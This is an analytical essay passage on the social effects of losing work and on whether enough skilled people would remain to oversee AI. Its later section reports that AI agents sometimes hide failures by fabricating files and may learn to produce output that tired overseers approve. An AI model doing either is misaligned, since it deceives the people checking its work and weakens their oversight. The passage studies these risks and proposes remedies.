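Of the studies of job loss, lotteries and basic income described here, only the American trial has a reported result on political knowledge. The payments lasted three years and gave people more free time, but Broockman wrote in December 2024 that they had no detectable effect on what people knew about politics. The trial can't show what people would know after ten years without a job.

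The American trial was also a small, accidental test of whether people credit officials for the right things. Recipients came to view their state's governor more favourably, although no governor had anything to do with the payments. OpenResearch tentatively suggests that people in a better mood think more kindly of whoever is in charge. Recipients also felt about 2 points warmer, on a scale of 0 to 100, towards their own and other racial groups. But mood can't easily explain why the effect on views of governors was larger in Illinois than in Texas.

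If the explanation is right, a government in office when machines made everyone richer could become popular without earning it. Comfortable voters might then be slower to notice when it served them badly. The rise in trust in the Finnish trial is ambiguous for a similar reason. Trust can encourage people to vote, but people who trust parliament more may also scrutinize it less.

Participants in the American trial who avoided politics gave several reasons, including anger at how divided the country had become. Some said they knew too little and lacked the time, energy or contacts to learn more. The payments gave recipients slightly more time, but didn't necessarily give them people to learn from. One of the few who became more active had met a politically involved friend while volunteering at a health clinic, and the friend brought her into a group that went to political events.

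That is only one person's story, but it suggests a harm from the retreat into private life that Kunze and Suppa found in Germany. Unemployed people saw more of their friends and relatives but spent less time in public places where they might meet someone new. Workplaces bring together people who would not have chosen each other's company. A society without workplaces would need other places where people could hear unfamiliar opinions and receive that kind of invitation.

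## Whole communities that lost work or no longer needed it

Most of the people described so far stopped working, or stopped needing to, while nearly everyone around them kept working. When a whole community stops working, its schools and clubs can change too, its government depends less on its labour, and children grow up under the new conditions. Few communities have experienced this, and those that did faced other upheavals at the same time, so causes are harder to establish than for lottery winners.

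### Marienthal

The best-known case is Marienthal, an Austrian village about 18 miles from Vienna that grew up around a textile mill. The mill closed in stages between July 1929 and February 1930, and two years later 367 of the village's 478 families had no one working. *Marienthal* (1933), by Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel, describes what became of them. Jahoda later built on this study in her list of the latent benefits of work.

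The research team kept a file on every family, recorded 62 life stories and asked 80 people to write down how they had spent a day, hour by hour. The researchers also collected school essays, family menus and the records of the library, shops and clubs. One researcher lived in the village for about six weeks. The team did not want its members to be mere observers, so they also handed out clothes, held free medical consultations and taught a dressmaking course.

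The villagers had far more free time than before but did less with it. Library loans fell by 49% between 1929 and 1931, although the library had stopped charging and had recently added books. Jahoda and colleagues attributed this mainly to a loss of readers. But loans per reader also fell by half, from 3.23 to 1.60, which would explain the whole drop even if no reader had left.

Subscriptions to the main Social Democratic newspaper fell by 60% and those to a lighter paper by only 27%, even though unemployed people could buy the Social Democratic paper for less than half the price of the other. Between 1927 and 1931 the party lost a third of its members, an athletic club about half and a choir 62%, though all three had cut their fees to almost nothing for unemployed people. Clubs that saved their members money did better. A cremation society, which spared members' families a sudden funeral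 bill, grew by 19%. Election turnout stayed above 90%, but Austrian law made voting compulsory.

The researchers timed people on the main street from behind a window. The men walked at an average of about 2.3 miles an hour and the women at 2.7. Of 68 men, 39 stopped at least three times on the way, compared with 3 of 32 women. One man described part of his morning with the words "In the meantime midday comes around."

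The women were just as poor, but they still had to cook, mend and look after children, and they did not lose track of time as the men did. This suggests that regular tasks can prevent some of the drift, even without a wage. Yet many women wanted to go back to the mill for the company of other people as well as the money, even though housework after an eight-hour shift had often kept them up late.

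The researchers sorted 100 families into four types.

| Type | Typical signs | Families | Monthly income per adult equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbroken | Orderly home, plans, still looking for work | 16 | 34 schillings |
| Resigned | Orderly home, few wants, no plans | 48 | 30 schillings |
| In despair | Orderly home, depression, no further job applications | 11 | 25 schillings |
| Apathetic | Neglected home and children, no plans even for the next day | 25 | 19 schillings |

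These were the neediest families. Across the whole village, Jahoda and colleagues estimate that 23% of families were unbroken, 70% were resigned, and 7% were in despair or apathetic. So the typical family had given up hoping for much but still ran its home well.

Poverty may explain much of the withdrawal, because families' attitudes varied with their income. Family incomes had dropped to about a quarter of their former level, and a difference of five schillings a month could determine whether a family got its children's shoes repaired. On the day before relief payments, half of the schoolchildren surveyed brought dry bread for lunch or nothing at all.

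The relief rules also discouraged activity, because anyone who did any paid work could lose their benefit. One man lost his after earning a little by playing the mouth organ. Few people could find work by moving, since Austria had more than 500,000 unemployed in a population of 6.5 million, according to McMurry, who reported on the study in 1933. Sixty villagers did emigrate, 47 of them under 40, so the researchers mostly met the people who had stayed behind. Nobody had timed the villagers' walking before the mill closed. Lazarsfeld later conceded that the team's sampling was probably never very good and that they had developed the family types by intuition.

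Some of the evidence points to recovery. The wrestling and football clubs disbanded but re-formed a year later. The theatre club put on four productions in 1929 and ten in 1930, though its manager complained that the actors had lost their enthusiasm. About fifty women joined the dressmaking course, which was so popular that the team extended it. People seem to have needed someone to organise an activity and invite them, as with volunteering in present-day Germany.

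The findings on young people are more worrying. Marienthal children asked for Christmas presents worth 12 schillings on average, compared with 36 in nearby villages. When the team offered a pair of trousers as a prize for the best essay on "How I see my future", only fifteen young people entered. The five apprentices among them had specific plans in the trades they were learning. The others wrote about socialism or a better world and said little about their own lives. This resembles Russell's worry about learning, because young people without a trade to learn had stopped planning for one. But the study can't show whether schoolchildren were learning less, because the mill had been closed for only two years and the team couldn't afford the tests it had planned.

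### A guaranteed job in the same town

Ninety years later, from October 2020 to March 2024, the Austrian employment service offered a job to every long-term unemployed resident of Gramatneusiedl, the municipality that includes Marienthal. Kasy and Lehner (2025) helped to design the programme and evaluated it in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal*. They matched 62 people in pairs by age, education, health and similar characteristics, then randomly chose which person in each pair would start four months earlier.

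Participants trained for about eight weeks and then took a job that paid at least the minimum wage for their occupation. Some worked for ordinary employers, who received a subsidy. Most joined a new social enterprise, where they renovated furniture, maintained public gardens or helped elderly residents. Everyone who received an offer accepted it, although they could have refused and kept their benefits.

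In February 2021, when only the first group had started work, its members had about €392 a month more than the second group. They also scored 0.11 higher on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines financial security with Jahoda's latent benefits. The improvements were clearest for financial strain and social recognition, and less certain for time structure, company and shared purpose. Wellbeing rose by 0.15 on a similar scale. Only about 21 people in each group answered most of these questions, so these estimates are rough. Unlike the experiment with Rohingya refugees, the trial can't separate the value of the job from the value of the pay, because the workers also had more money.

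People still waiting for their jobs rated their own social status higher than similar unemployed people in other towns rated theirs. They had just begun training and knew work was coming. The comparison is less reliable because only about a third of the people in the other towns answered the survey. But the result fits the evidence that unemployed people feel better once others stop regarding them as unemployed.

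Kasy and Lehner also compared the whole town with a weighted blend of similar towns. Long-term unemployment fell by about 1.5 percentage points, to under 1% of the working-age population, and they found no sign that the new jobs had displaced ordinary ones. Over three and a half years, participants spent an average of 771 days in work, compared with 216 for similar people elsewhere. Subsidised jobs accounted for 556 of the participants' days and 38 of the others', so their share of the difference was

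(556 − 38) ÷ (771 − 216) = 93%.

The programme increased public spending by €242 a month for each eligible person, or 28%. It mostly created work that the market had not supplied, and people still benefited, which is encouraging for a society that wants to keep some jobs for their own sake. But the participants were about 60 people in a labour force of around 4,000, so most of their neighbours still worked, and the pandemic was disrupting everyone's lives. None of the reported results measures skill. Like the refugees with their tally sheets, the participants could also believe that someone needed their work.

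### Regions that lost their factories

Parts of the United States lost much of their manufacturing after 1990, as imports from China and elsewhere grew. *When Work Disappears* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2019) compared areas whose industries faced strong foreign competition with areas where competition was weaker. It also separated losses in industries that mostly employed men from losses in those that mostly employed women.

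Where men's jobs disappeared, fewer young people married and had children. More young men were idle, and more died early. A larger share of children grew up poor with a single parent. Where the lost jobs were mainly women's, marriage did not decline in the same way. This suggests that men's lower standing as earners contributed to the change in family life, and that poverty alone did not cause it.

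This evidence covers a whole generation, a much longer period than the Marienthal study covered. It also suggests how adults losing work could make their children less competent, since the children may grow up with less money and without the help of two parents. But in the same years opioids spread through many of these areas, tax revenue fell as local economies shrank, and some residents could move away. Most people in these regions also kept their jobs, so men without work still compared themselves with working neighbours. An automated society that paid everyone generously would avoid some of these problems, though perhaps not the loss of standing.

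### Income for everyone, with the jobs still there

Since 1982, Alaska has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend, usually between $1,000 and $2,000, from a fund built on oil revenue. *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (Jones and Marinescu, 2022) compared Alaska with a blend of other states and found no effect on the share of people with a job, but part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points.

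"The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers ..." suggests that a few people worked less, but that residents spent their dividends locally and so created jobs for others. Lottery studies can't detect this job creation. The same spending would create few jobs under broad automation, because machines would supply most of what people bought. Alaska had also abolished its income tax two years before the first dividend, which may have encouraged people to work.

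The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians, in North Carolina, opened a casino in the 1990s and began sharing part of the profits equally among its members. Each adult received about $4,000 a year. Researchers were already following local children, so *Parents' Incomes and Children's Outcomes* (Akee, Copeland and colleagues, 2010) could compare Cherokee children with their neighbours, and younger Cherokee children with those who had nearly grown up before the payments began. Parents did not work noticeably less, and among the poorest families, an extra $4,000 a year led to about one more year of schooling for the children by age 21.

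Here, children who grew up with an unearned income studied more. But the tribe held each child's share in trust and paid it out earlier to those who finished high school, so some may have stayed at school for the money. The casino also brought jobs and paid for public services. And the children had reason to expect that education would help them find work, while children under broad automation might not.

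The payments may have affected voting a generation later. In *Family Income and the Intergenerational Transmission of Voting Behavior* (2018), Akee and colleagues found that children from initially poorer families became more likely to vote as adults, while their parents' voting did not change. Most basic income trials would miss an effect like this because they follow only adults for a few years. A loss of income or schooling in childhood could likewise reduce participation long after the adults had adjusted.

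### Guaranteed jobs in the Gulf

Citizens of the Gulf oil states come closer to not needing the labour market. Chan and colleagues report that in 2001 most of these states employed more than 60% of their working citizens in the public sector, and the United Arab Emirates employed 90%. Across Arab countries, public-sector employees say they are happier and more satisfied than private-sector employees. Public-sector jobs have traditionally offered better pay, more security and lighter workloads.

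So undemanding work is compatible with high wellbeing. The comparison doesn't show that the jobs caused the wellbeing, because well-connected families may get these jobs more easily. Much of the evidence also comes from Arab countries in general.

The effect on competence is less encouraging. Many young citizens wait for a public post rather than take a private job. If a secure post pays well regardless of skill, a student gains less from mastering something difficult. Foreign workers do most of the private sector's work, from construction to engineering. After oil prices fell in 2014, governments tried to move citizens into private firms, but citizens' reservation wages (the lowest pay they would accept) were high, and too few had the skills that firms wanted.

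None of this proves that Gulf citizens lost abilities. Oil money also paid for schools and universities within a few decades, in countries where many adults had never learned to read. Today's citizens are far better educated than their grandparents, and it is hard to know what they would have learned if they had needed private-sector jobs. There is stronger evidence that guaranteed jobs weaken the incentive to learn certain skills than that they make people less capable overall.

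The states can manage this way because foreign experts do the skilled work that citizens don't. Machines would play a similar role under broad automation. But a foreign engineer can train a citizen to replace her and can answer questions in a language they both understand, and she learned her trade in a country where people still need to work.

Citizens who don't supply most of the labour also have less bargaining power. They can't halt the economy by refusing to work, and their rulers depend more on oil than on taxes. Chan and colleagues report that when people objected to subsidy cuts, governments often restricted civic life and increased repression. In Marienthal, the whole workforce joined a national textile strike in 1925, but five years later the villagers could no longer strike because they had no work.

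However, the Gulf monarchies are older than their oil wealth, so guaranteed jobs did not create their political systems. Alaska also depends largely on oil, and its residents have kept their elections and courts. People who already have strong political rights may be able to keep them without the leverage of being needed as workers. The Gulf is a reason to doubt that people could easily win such rights once that leverage is gone.

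### Hereditary leisure classes

Some families have lived without paid work for centuries. In *After Work, We'll Have Each Other* (2026), Clara Collier argues that they give a fair idea of what people do when work no longer earns them respect. She describes the duke of Saint-Simon, a courtier of Louis XIV who devoted much of his life to disputes over rank, such as whether magistrates could wear a certain hat in front of dukes. She also cites the historian Antoine Lilti, who studied the letters and memoirs of people who attended the Paris salons. The guests mostly exchanged political gossip, despite the salons' reputation for philosophy.

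Her most recent example comes from Susan Ostrander's 1984 study of upper-class women in an American city. Almost none of them had ever expected to have a job, and they spent much of their time raising money for the opera, hospitals and charities. About a third disliked this work but felt they had to do it. Few seemed to care much whether it achieved anything. One told Ostrander, "It's that illusion of being useful that's satisfying."

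Collier concludes that people who can't earn respect through what they do look for it in the group they belong to, and then guard its boundaries. She finds the same habit among the working-class Italian Americans whom the sociologist Herbert Gans studied in Boston's West End in the 1950s. They had jobs but took little pride in them, and lived for the company of relatives and old friends. Boys who did well at school risked being bullied. When the city decided to demolish the neighbourhood, the residents repeatedly failed to organise against it because they distrusted anyone who tried to lead. So close friendships may not be enough for people to act together politically. But Gans thought poverty and hostile officials explained much of the residents' distrust, and the most ambitious families had already moved away.

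Leisure classes also produced serious scholars. Henry Cavendish, the grandson of two dukes, measured the density of the Earth in 1798. Charles Darwin lived on family money and investments and never needed a salary. Both worked hard at problems nobody paid them to solve, which is difficult to explain if people learn only because they must.

Saint-Simon is remembered for his vanity and Darwin for his genius, so neither shows what was typical. Even the ordinary members of these classes were unusual. Their families had gained wealth and power, often by force or royal favour, and then paid for tutors and universities. Servants gave them time to study. Many also had duties, such as running estates or commanding soldiers. Most importantly, other people grew the food and kept the accounts, so a society could survive even if many members of these classes were incompetent.

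The courtiers seem to have kept the will to make an effort. Saint-Simon was a sharp observer, and Catherine the Great, whose memoirs Collier also discusses, became very skilled at court politics. Courtiers worked hard at whatever brought status, much as professional Go players still do, and left the dull work to servants.

### Does it help if everyone is out of work?

Studies of social norms disagree about whether unemployed people suffer less when those around them are also jobless. The whole village of Marienthal declined together, but Jahoda and colleagues thought that sharing unemployment might have delayed despair. They saw none of the extreme breakdowns that others had reported among homeless unemployed men in Germany, and suspected that people would give up sooner, and at a higher income, where their neighbours still worked. Political quarrels also became milder, perhaps because everyone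 was in the same position.

Not all relations improved. Villagers sent the authorities 28 reports of neighbours working illegally in 1930 and 1931, most of them false, up from nine reports in the previous two years. But the relief rules gave people something to report, and an unconditional income would remove that source of spite.

Shared joblessness probably makes people less ashamed but weakens the institutions they could turn to. An unemployed man in Vienna could still join a club that other people's wages supported. In Marienthal, the workers had built a nursery school for their children, and it closed because they could no longer pay the teacher. Some of the most energetic young people, who might have run new clubs, had left. Men in America's factory regions may have had weaker local institutions without feeling any less ashamed, because the rest of the country still expected them to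 work.

If machines made everyone rich, a community could pay the teacher, so the damage that came from poverty need not recur. It is less certain that people would do the unpaid work themselves. Marienthal had a large park that its residents had once been proud of. After the mill closed, nobody looked after it and weeds covered the paths, although almost everyone had time and the work required little money.

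## Whether enough people would remain able to oversee AI

A society might need only a small share of its people to oversee AI, just as Marienthal needed only a few willing gardeners to maintain its park. Human oversight would then depend less on the average person than on whether enough capable people remain and whether anyone has to listen to them.

### What an overseer needs

A hospital pharmacist who oversees an AI system that sets drug doses needs to know enough pharmacology to recognise a dangerous dose, and enough about the system to know where it tends to go wrong. She has to be paying attention when a dangerous dose comes up. She also needs the authority to block it, and the will to do so when the system is nearly always right and forty patients are waiting.

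European law covers most of this list. The EU's AI Act has special rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or border control. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires companies to design these systems so that overseers can understand their limits, notice malfunctions, override their output and stop them safely. Overseers must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output without thinking. When a system identifies someone remotely, for example by their face, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match, with some exceptions for policing and border control. *Article 26* adds that organisations using high-risk systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them.

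None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved their start from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. It attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities. It also softened companies' duty to ensure that their staff understand AI well enough. Companies now have to take measures that support such understanding.

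Neither article explains how to tell whether an overseer is competent or how often to recheck. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) predicts that the methods will range from checklists to experiments. A checklist might cover whether the pharmacist knows that people tend to trust AI too much. An experiment could test whether she catches a wrong dose, which is much closer to what patients need.

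The law also can't make overseers willing to intervene. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends that organisations stop rewarding overseers for sheer output, and that nobody oversee a system if they benefit from its approval. A pharmacist whose bonus depends on how many prescriptions she clears has a reason not to check them too closely.

### How oversight wears down the overseer

Even a well-chosen overseer may get worse at the job. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Bainbridge described how automating an industrial process can add to its human operators' problems. Designers automate because they see operators as unreliable, but designers make mistakes too. They also leave operators with whatever they couldn't automate, which she called "an arbitrary collection of tasks" (quoted in Inner Airmanship's *Isn't it ironic, don't you think*, 2018).

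Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020) quotes another of her points, that taking away the easy parts of a job can make the difficult parts harder. A pharmacist who no longer handles routine prescriptions sees only the unusual ones and gradually loses her feel for normal doses. She also needs time to switch from watching the system to taking over from it.

Bainbridge also worried that the first people to monitor an automated plant, who had often run it by hand, relied on skills that later operators would have no chance to learn. An automated society could likewise oversee its machines quite well for one generation and discover the problem only in the next.

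*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that AI agents, which carry out many steps of a task on their own, make human oversight even harder. They produce plans, reasoning and actions faster than anyone can follow, and overseers who keep clicking "approve" eventually stop paying attention. Experienced programmers often assume that an agent will do what its plan describes and that code is correct if it passes its tests. Agents also sometimes hide their failures, for example by fabricating files.

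The paper describes a possible feedback loop:

1. A tired overseer approves a plan without examining it.
2. The developer counts the approval as a success and uses it to train the next version.
3. The next version learns to produce what tired people approve, such as confident summaries that are easy to skim.
4. Overseers find it harder to notice problems, and approve even more.

Each step is plausible, but the paper is an argument based on other people's research and does not measure the whole loop. Much of its evidence comes from short studies and from programmers' accounts of their own boredom. The research on pilots and doctors is consistent with the argument but can't show how overseers change over ten years. Still, all of these people had jobs, so paying experts to watch AI would not be enough to keep them competent if watching is all they do.

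### Losing the power to act

People could also lose control without losing any ability. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures have served human interests partly because they needed people to work, pay taxes and take part. If AI can do these things, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want. The paper cites a similar scenario by Critch and Russell, in which institutions hand over control because automated firms act faster and prefer to deal with one another.

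In this account, a country could have fifty thousand superb engineers and its government could still ignore them. The Gulf states, whose rulers depend more on oil than on their citizens' work, offer limited support for this view. The prediction also depends on technical progress. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment all assume AI will keep improving without interruption.

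Oversight can fail for reasons other than lost skill. *AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) describes an algorithm that the Dutch tax authority used from 2013 to 2019 to flag possible fraud in childcare benefit claims. The algorithm treated dual nationality as a sign of risk. According to a parliamentary inquiry, the authority wrongly accused about 26,000 families and violated basic principles of the rule of law. The failure was mainly institutional, and more capable staff might not have prevented it.

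But ability and power are connected. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that handing tasks to AI does not by itself disempower people permanently, because they may still have the right to decide, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can change the arrangement. Replacing the system depends on skill, however. If only the AI can set drug doses, the hospital can't credibly threaten to switch it off, even if the law lets the pharmacist do so.

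Frimpong also argues that withdrawing an AI system does not bring back the human judgement it displaced. He bases this only on reasoning about how organisations work, and he acknowledges that nobody has documented how Amazon's abandoned hiring tool, one of his two main examples, affected recruiters afterwards.

### Falling ability or missing training

A shortage of overseers could arise because people become less able or because nobody trains them. Two invented examples help to compare these risks.

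In the first case, everyone's ability falls by 0.3 standard deviations, roughly the decline that ten years of retirement would cause at the rates in Arnhold's European study. Suppose scores follow a bell curve, their spread stays the same, and the country has 50 million adults.

| Ability the job requires | Share who have it today | Share after the fall | Number of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 SD above today's average | 2.3% | 1.1% | From 1.1 million to 540,000 |
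| 3 SD above today's average | 0.13% | 0.05% | From 67,000 to 24,000 |

In the second example, ability stays the same but nobody new enters the profession. If careers last 40 years and experts' ages are evenly spread, the share still working is

1 − (years since training stopped ÷ 40).

Half of the experts have retired after 20 years, and the last one retires after 40.

Now suppose that the country needs 50,000 overseers who are at least 2 SD above today's average. After the fall in ability, more than ten times that number would still be capable of learning the job. If training stopped, only 25,000 would be left after 20 years, however many talented people the country had. If they had also stopped practising and lost skill at the estimated rate for Greek teachers, each would have about 42% of their former skill. The profession as a whole would then have

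0.5 × 0.42 = 21%

of the skill it started with.

A halt in training is usually a greater danger than a fall in average ability, except for work that requires very rare ability. When the average falls, the number of people at the top of the range shrinks by the largest proportion. At a threshold of 3 SD, the country would have only 24,000 suitable people for 50,000 posts, and some of them would prefer other work.

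Restarting training also gets harder with time. If a new expert needs ten years of supervised practice, the last recruits would have to start within about 30 years to have working experts supervise them throughout. Retired experts could help for a while longer. Halving recruitment would be much less damaging than stopping it, since the profession would shrink to half its size over 40 years and then hold steady.

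### A model of irreversible dependence

These examples assume that training stops. *The enrichment paradox* instead tries to explain how a society could slide into dependence through people's everyday choices. It follows human capability, H, and the share of tasks that people delegate to AI, D, both on a scale from 0 to 1:

change in H = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

change in D = γ(K − H)D(1 − D) + δD²(1 − D)

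The first part of the top line represents learning. People learn faster when they already know something (H), when they have more left to learn (1 − H), and when they do more tasks themselves (1 − D). With the small number ε included, they can relearn a little even when they know nothing. The second part represents forgetting, which increases with delegation. In the bottom line, K is the AI's capability. People delegate more when the AI is better than they are and when everyone else is delegating.

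Suppose that capability is 0.8, people delegate half of their tasks, and the AI's capability is 0.9. With the paper's usual settings (α = 0.05, β = 0.03, γ and δ = 0.5, ε = 0.01), the changes in one step are:

H: 0.004 from learning − 0.012 from forgetting = −0.008

D: 0.0125 from the AI's advantage + 0.0625 from social pressure = +0.075

In the model, people lose capability slowly but quickly come to delegate more to AI, mostly because they copy one another. The danger it predicts therefore depends heavily on a guess about social pressure.

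The paper's main claim is that capability collapses once K passes a threshold of about 0.85. In simulations of 100 people, average capability ended above 0.80 when K was below 0.80, but at 0.59 when K was 0.85 and at 0.16 when K was 0.90. However, the threshold appears only in simulations that add random variation to the equations and start people at a capability of about 0.8. Under the equations alone, a society that starts with capability of 0.95 and very little delegation stays near full capability as long as K is below 1.

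Once AI is better than people at everything the model covers, the model's only stable outcome is full dependence. AI surpassed chess and Go players years ago without making them dependent, but the rules of those games forbid players from delegating to it. The model has no equivalent rule unless someone adds one.

Real data support the model less than its statistics suggest. The main test uses mathematics scores from PISA, an international exam for 15-year-olds, in 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, with internet use standing in for delegation to AI. With three fitted numbers, the model accounts for 94.6% of the variation in scores. *The enrichment paradox* reports that the model has a lower, and so better, score than simpler models on BIC, a measure that penalises each extra fitted number.

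But the model also needs a starting score for each country, presumably its first PISA result, and the paper doesn't count these. Including them would raise the model's BIC by

15 × ln(102) = 69,

from 521 to 590, which is worse than the simpler models' 547 and 541. (There were 102 scores in all.) Much of the variation is also between countries that scored differently from the start, which any model with the right starting points would capture.

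The test can't confirm a threshold in any case, because it takes internet use as given and never uses the second equation. Internet use rose alongside many other changes in schools and families. The paper acknowledges that it can't establish cause and calls the threshold a hypothesis. Its estimates of how fast people forget are also doubtful, for the reasons given earlier.

The claim that dependence is practically irreversible is weaker still. The paper's supplement estimates that a society with no capability, and no AI to delegate to, would need about 2,000 time units to get halfway back. Elsewhere, the paper gives a recovery time of 77.8 units. Solving the equation gives

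ln(0.51 ÷ 0.005) ÷ (0.05 × 1.01) = 92 units.

That is also about how long capability takes to fall from 0.8 to 0.05 when people delegate everything. So in this model, people who stop delegating can recover about as fast as they declined. People stay dependent because they have no reason to stop delegating while the AI works. The length of a time unit is unclear, so 92 units could mean eight years or ninety.

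The model still shows how sensible individual choices could add up to a loss nobody wanted, as Russell feared. It can't predict when the loss would happen or how long it would last.

### Could a small group of experts be enough?

Many people would reply that overseeing AI doesn't require the whole population. A rich society could train and pay fifty thousand specialists, much as countries today rely on small numbers of air traffic controllers.

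The examples above support this reply as long as training continues. But a small group can't check everything. Suppose 50,000 overseers each spend six hours a day on ten-minute checks. Together they could make 1.8 million checks a day. If AI systems took a billion important actions a day (an invented figure), the overseers could check fewer than one in 500.

Whether that is enough depends on the kind of failure. A fault that affected one action in 100,000 would turn up about 18 times in each day's random sample, so capable overseers should find it quickly. They would almost certainly miss a single disastrous action, so they would need to prevent it by limiting what AI systems may do without permission, and by saving human attention for the riskiest decisions, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends.

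A small group of overseers would also hold a great deal of power. Other citizens would have to judge whether the overseers were honest and whose interests they served, and most people already know little about the politicians they elect. Training more experts would not solve this problem. Several independent groups of overseers might help by exposing one another's mistakes, but the country would then need more overseers.

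A second reply is that schooling can outlast jobs. Children already study poetry and history that few will use at work, and governments can require school whatever happens to employment. Cherokee children whose families received casino payments stayed in school longer, though they could still expect education to help them find work.

Keeping schools open also doesn't guarantee that children learn. The average PISA mathematics score in OECD countries fell from 500 in 2003 to 472 in 2022, although employers still paid well for mathematics. More than half of that fall came after 2018, a period that includes the pandemic, but 11 points came earlier. School can't replace practice at work either. A graduate in pharmacology becomes a good pharmacist by handling thousands of ordinary prescriptions, which are the first ones a hospital would automate. So schooling could maintain a supply of people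 able to learn the job, but they would still need that practice before they could do it.

The third reply is that people can often verify work they couldn't produce themselves. Someone who can't solve a sudoku can still check a completed one. If AI tools make checking easier, overseers may not need to be nearly as skilled as the systems they oversee.

The AI-written mathematics of 2026 is a good test of whether people can still oversee AI. AI systems proved several famous open problems that year, and many of the proofs were in a form that a proof checker could verify. A proof checker is a program that confirms each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. People can therefore rely on a checked proof without trusting the AI that wrote it or being able to find the proof themselves.

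But the checker confirms only that the proof establishes a formal statement, and people have to judge whether that statement expresses the problem they cared about. In Lean, a widely used proof checker, dividing a number by zero gives zero by convention, and so does subtracting 3 from 2 if both are natural numbers. Mathematicians who know these conventions can easily allow for them, but someone who doesn't know them might accept a statement that is true only because of a convention and has nothing to do with the original question.

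Reading a statement and its definitions takes far less effort than finding a proof, but it still takes training in the field. People also need to understand mathematics to decide which results matter and what to ask next. Proof checkers greatly reduce the number of experts mathematics needs, but it still needs some.

Most other work is harder to check. Nobody can formally define a fair decision about childcare benefits the way engineers can specify that a program must never read another user's files. AI systems can review each other's work in such cases, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests "guardian agents" that would warn overseers when their attention slips. But systems trained in similar ways may make the same mistakes, and an AI's explanations can make people trust it too much, so someone would still have to judge how well the reviewing systems work.

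The paper argues that nobody has demonstrated that AI will reliably do what people want, although some people expect such reliability to make oversight unnecessary. It adds that people's approval is a poor guide to reliability, since they tend to prefer fluent and agreeable answers. Losing overseers would matter much less if AI did become that reliable, but a society would need capable overseers to find out whether it had.

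### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Researchers have proposed many ways to keep overseers capable. Most of the evidence for these remedies comes from other settings, and none of it shows that one works for people who oversee AI for many years.

| Remedy | What it could preserve | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Protected training posts | A supply of new experts | Greek teachers improved when they taught and got worse while they waited |
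| Regular unaided practice | The skills of existing experts | Simulations, and indirect evidence from pilots |
| Simulators | Readiness for rare failures | Airlines have long used them, and they reveal weak skills |
| Planted errors | Attention | A direct measure of whether overseers notice mistakes, but little sign yet of lasting benefits |
| Civic service | Citizens' involvement and will to act | Guaranteed jobs improved wellbeing in one Austrian town |

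The case for protected training posts is the strongest. An employer would keep some junior jobs for people even though a machine could do the work more cheaply, and would accept the extra cost in order to have experts later. The Greek evidence suggests that people gain skill by doing the real job, and the example of a profession without recruits shows why this matters. Nobody has tested whether trainees would work as hard if they knew a machine could do the task. Like the refugees in Bangladesh, they might need to believe their work mattered to someone, for example because they had a real prospect of becoming overseers.

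Unaided practice is the remedy that *The enrichment paradox* examines most closely. The paper claims that reserving 20% of tasks for people would preserve most human capability, but its own simulations are less encouraging. With AI capability at 0.9, people who started at about 0.8 ended at:

- 0.16 with no rule
- 0.31 with 20% of tasks reserved
- 0.42 with 30%
- 0.53 with 40%

A 20% rule therefore nearly doubled what was left, but people still lost more than 60% of what they had at the start. These numbers are no more reliable than the model that produced them. American aviation authorities already recommend that pilots fly by hand more often in quiet phases of flight. But pilots seem to keep hand-flying skill better than the reasoning that computers do for them, so unaided practice should probably focus on diagnosis and decisions, which take more time to rehearse.

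Simulators are well suited to maintaining skills because an instructor can create a failure that might occur once in thirty years. They also show which skills have faded before anyone has to rely on those skills. But designers have to imagine a failure before they can simulate it, and AI systems may fail in ways that nobody has imagined. Simulators also can't fully reproduce the pressure of a real emergency, because trainees know that a simulated crash hurts no one.

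Employers could test overseers' attention during ordinary work by occasionally planting known mistakes in the AI's output and checking whether the overseers catch them. An overseer who missed several could take a break, move to other work or retrain. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* warns that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that managers might misuse the results. Overseers could also learn to spot the planted mistakes while missing real ones. The same paper suggests asking overseers to record their own decision before they see the AI's, which would at least keep them thinking. But early evidence suggests that people dislike systems designed to stop them relying too much on AI.

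Civic service, in which citizens would spend some months helping to run public services, has the weakest evidence as a way to preserve competence, because the evaluation of the guaranteed jobs in Gramatneusiedl reported no results on skill. A few months would hardly make anyone an expert in AI, but they might show citizens how public services use it and bring together people who would otherwise never meet.

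Few companies would pay for these remedies voluntarily. A firm whose staff worked without AI one day in five would produce less on those days than its competitors, and the benefit would come years later, perhaps to someone else. Airlines accept regular simulator checks partly because regulators require them of every airline. Rules for AI overseers would probably have to apply to every company too, and governments would have to introduce them while enough experts remained to run the training and mark the tests.
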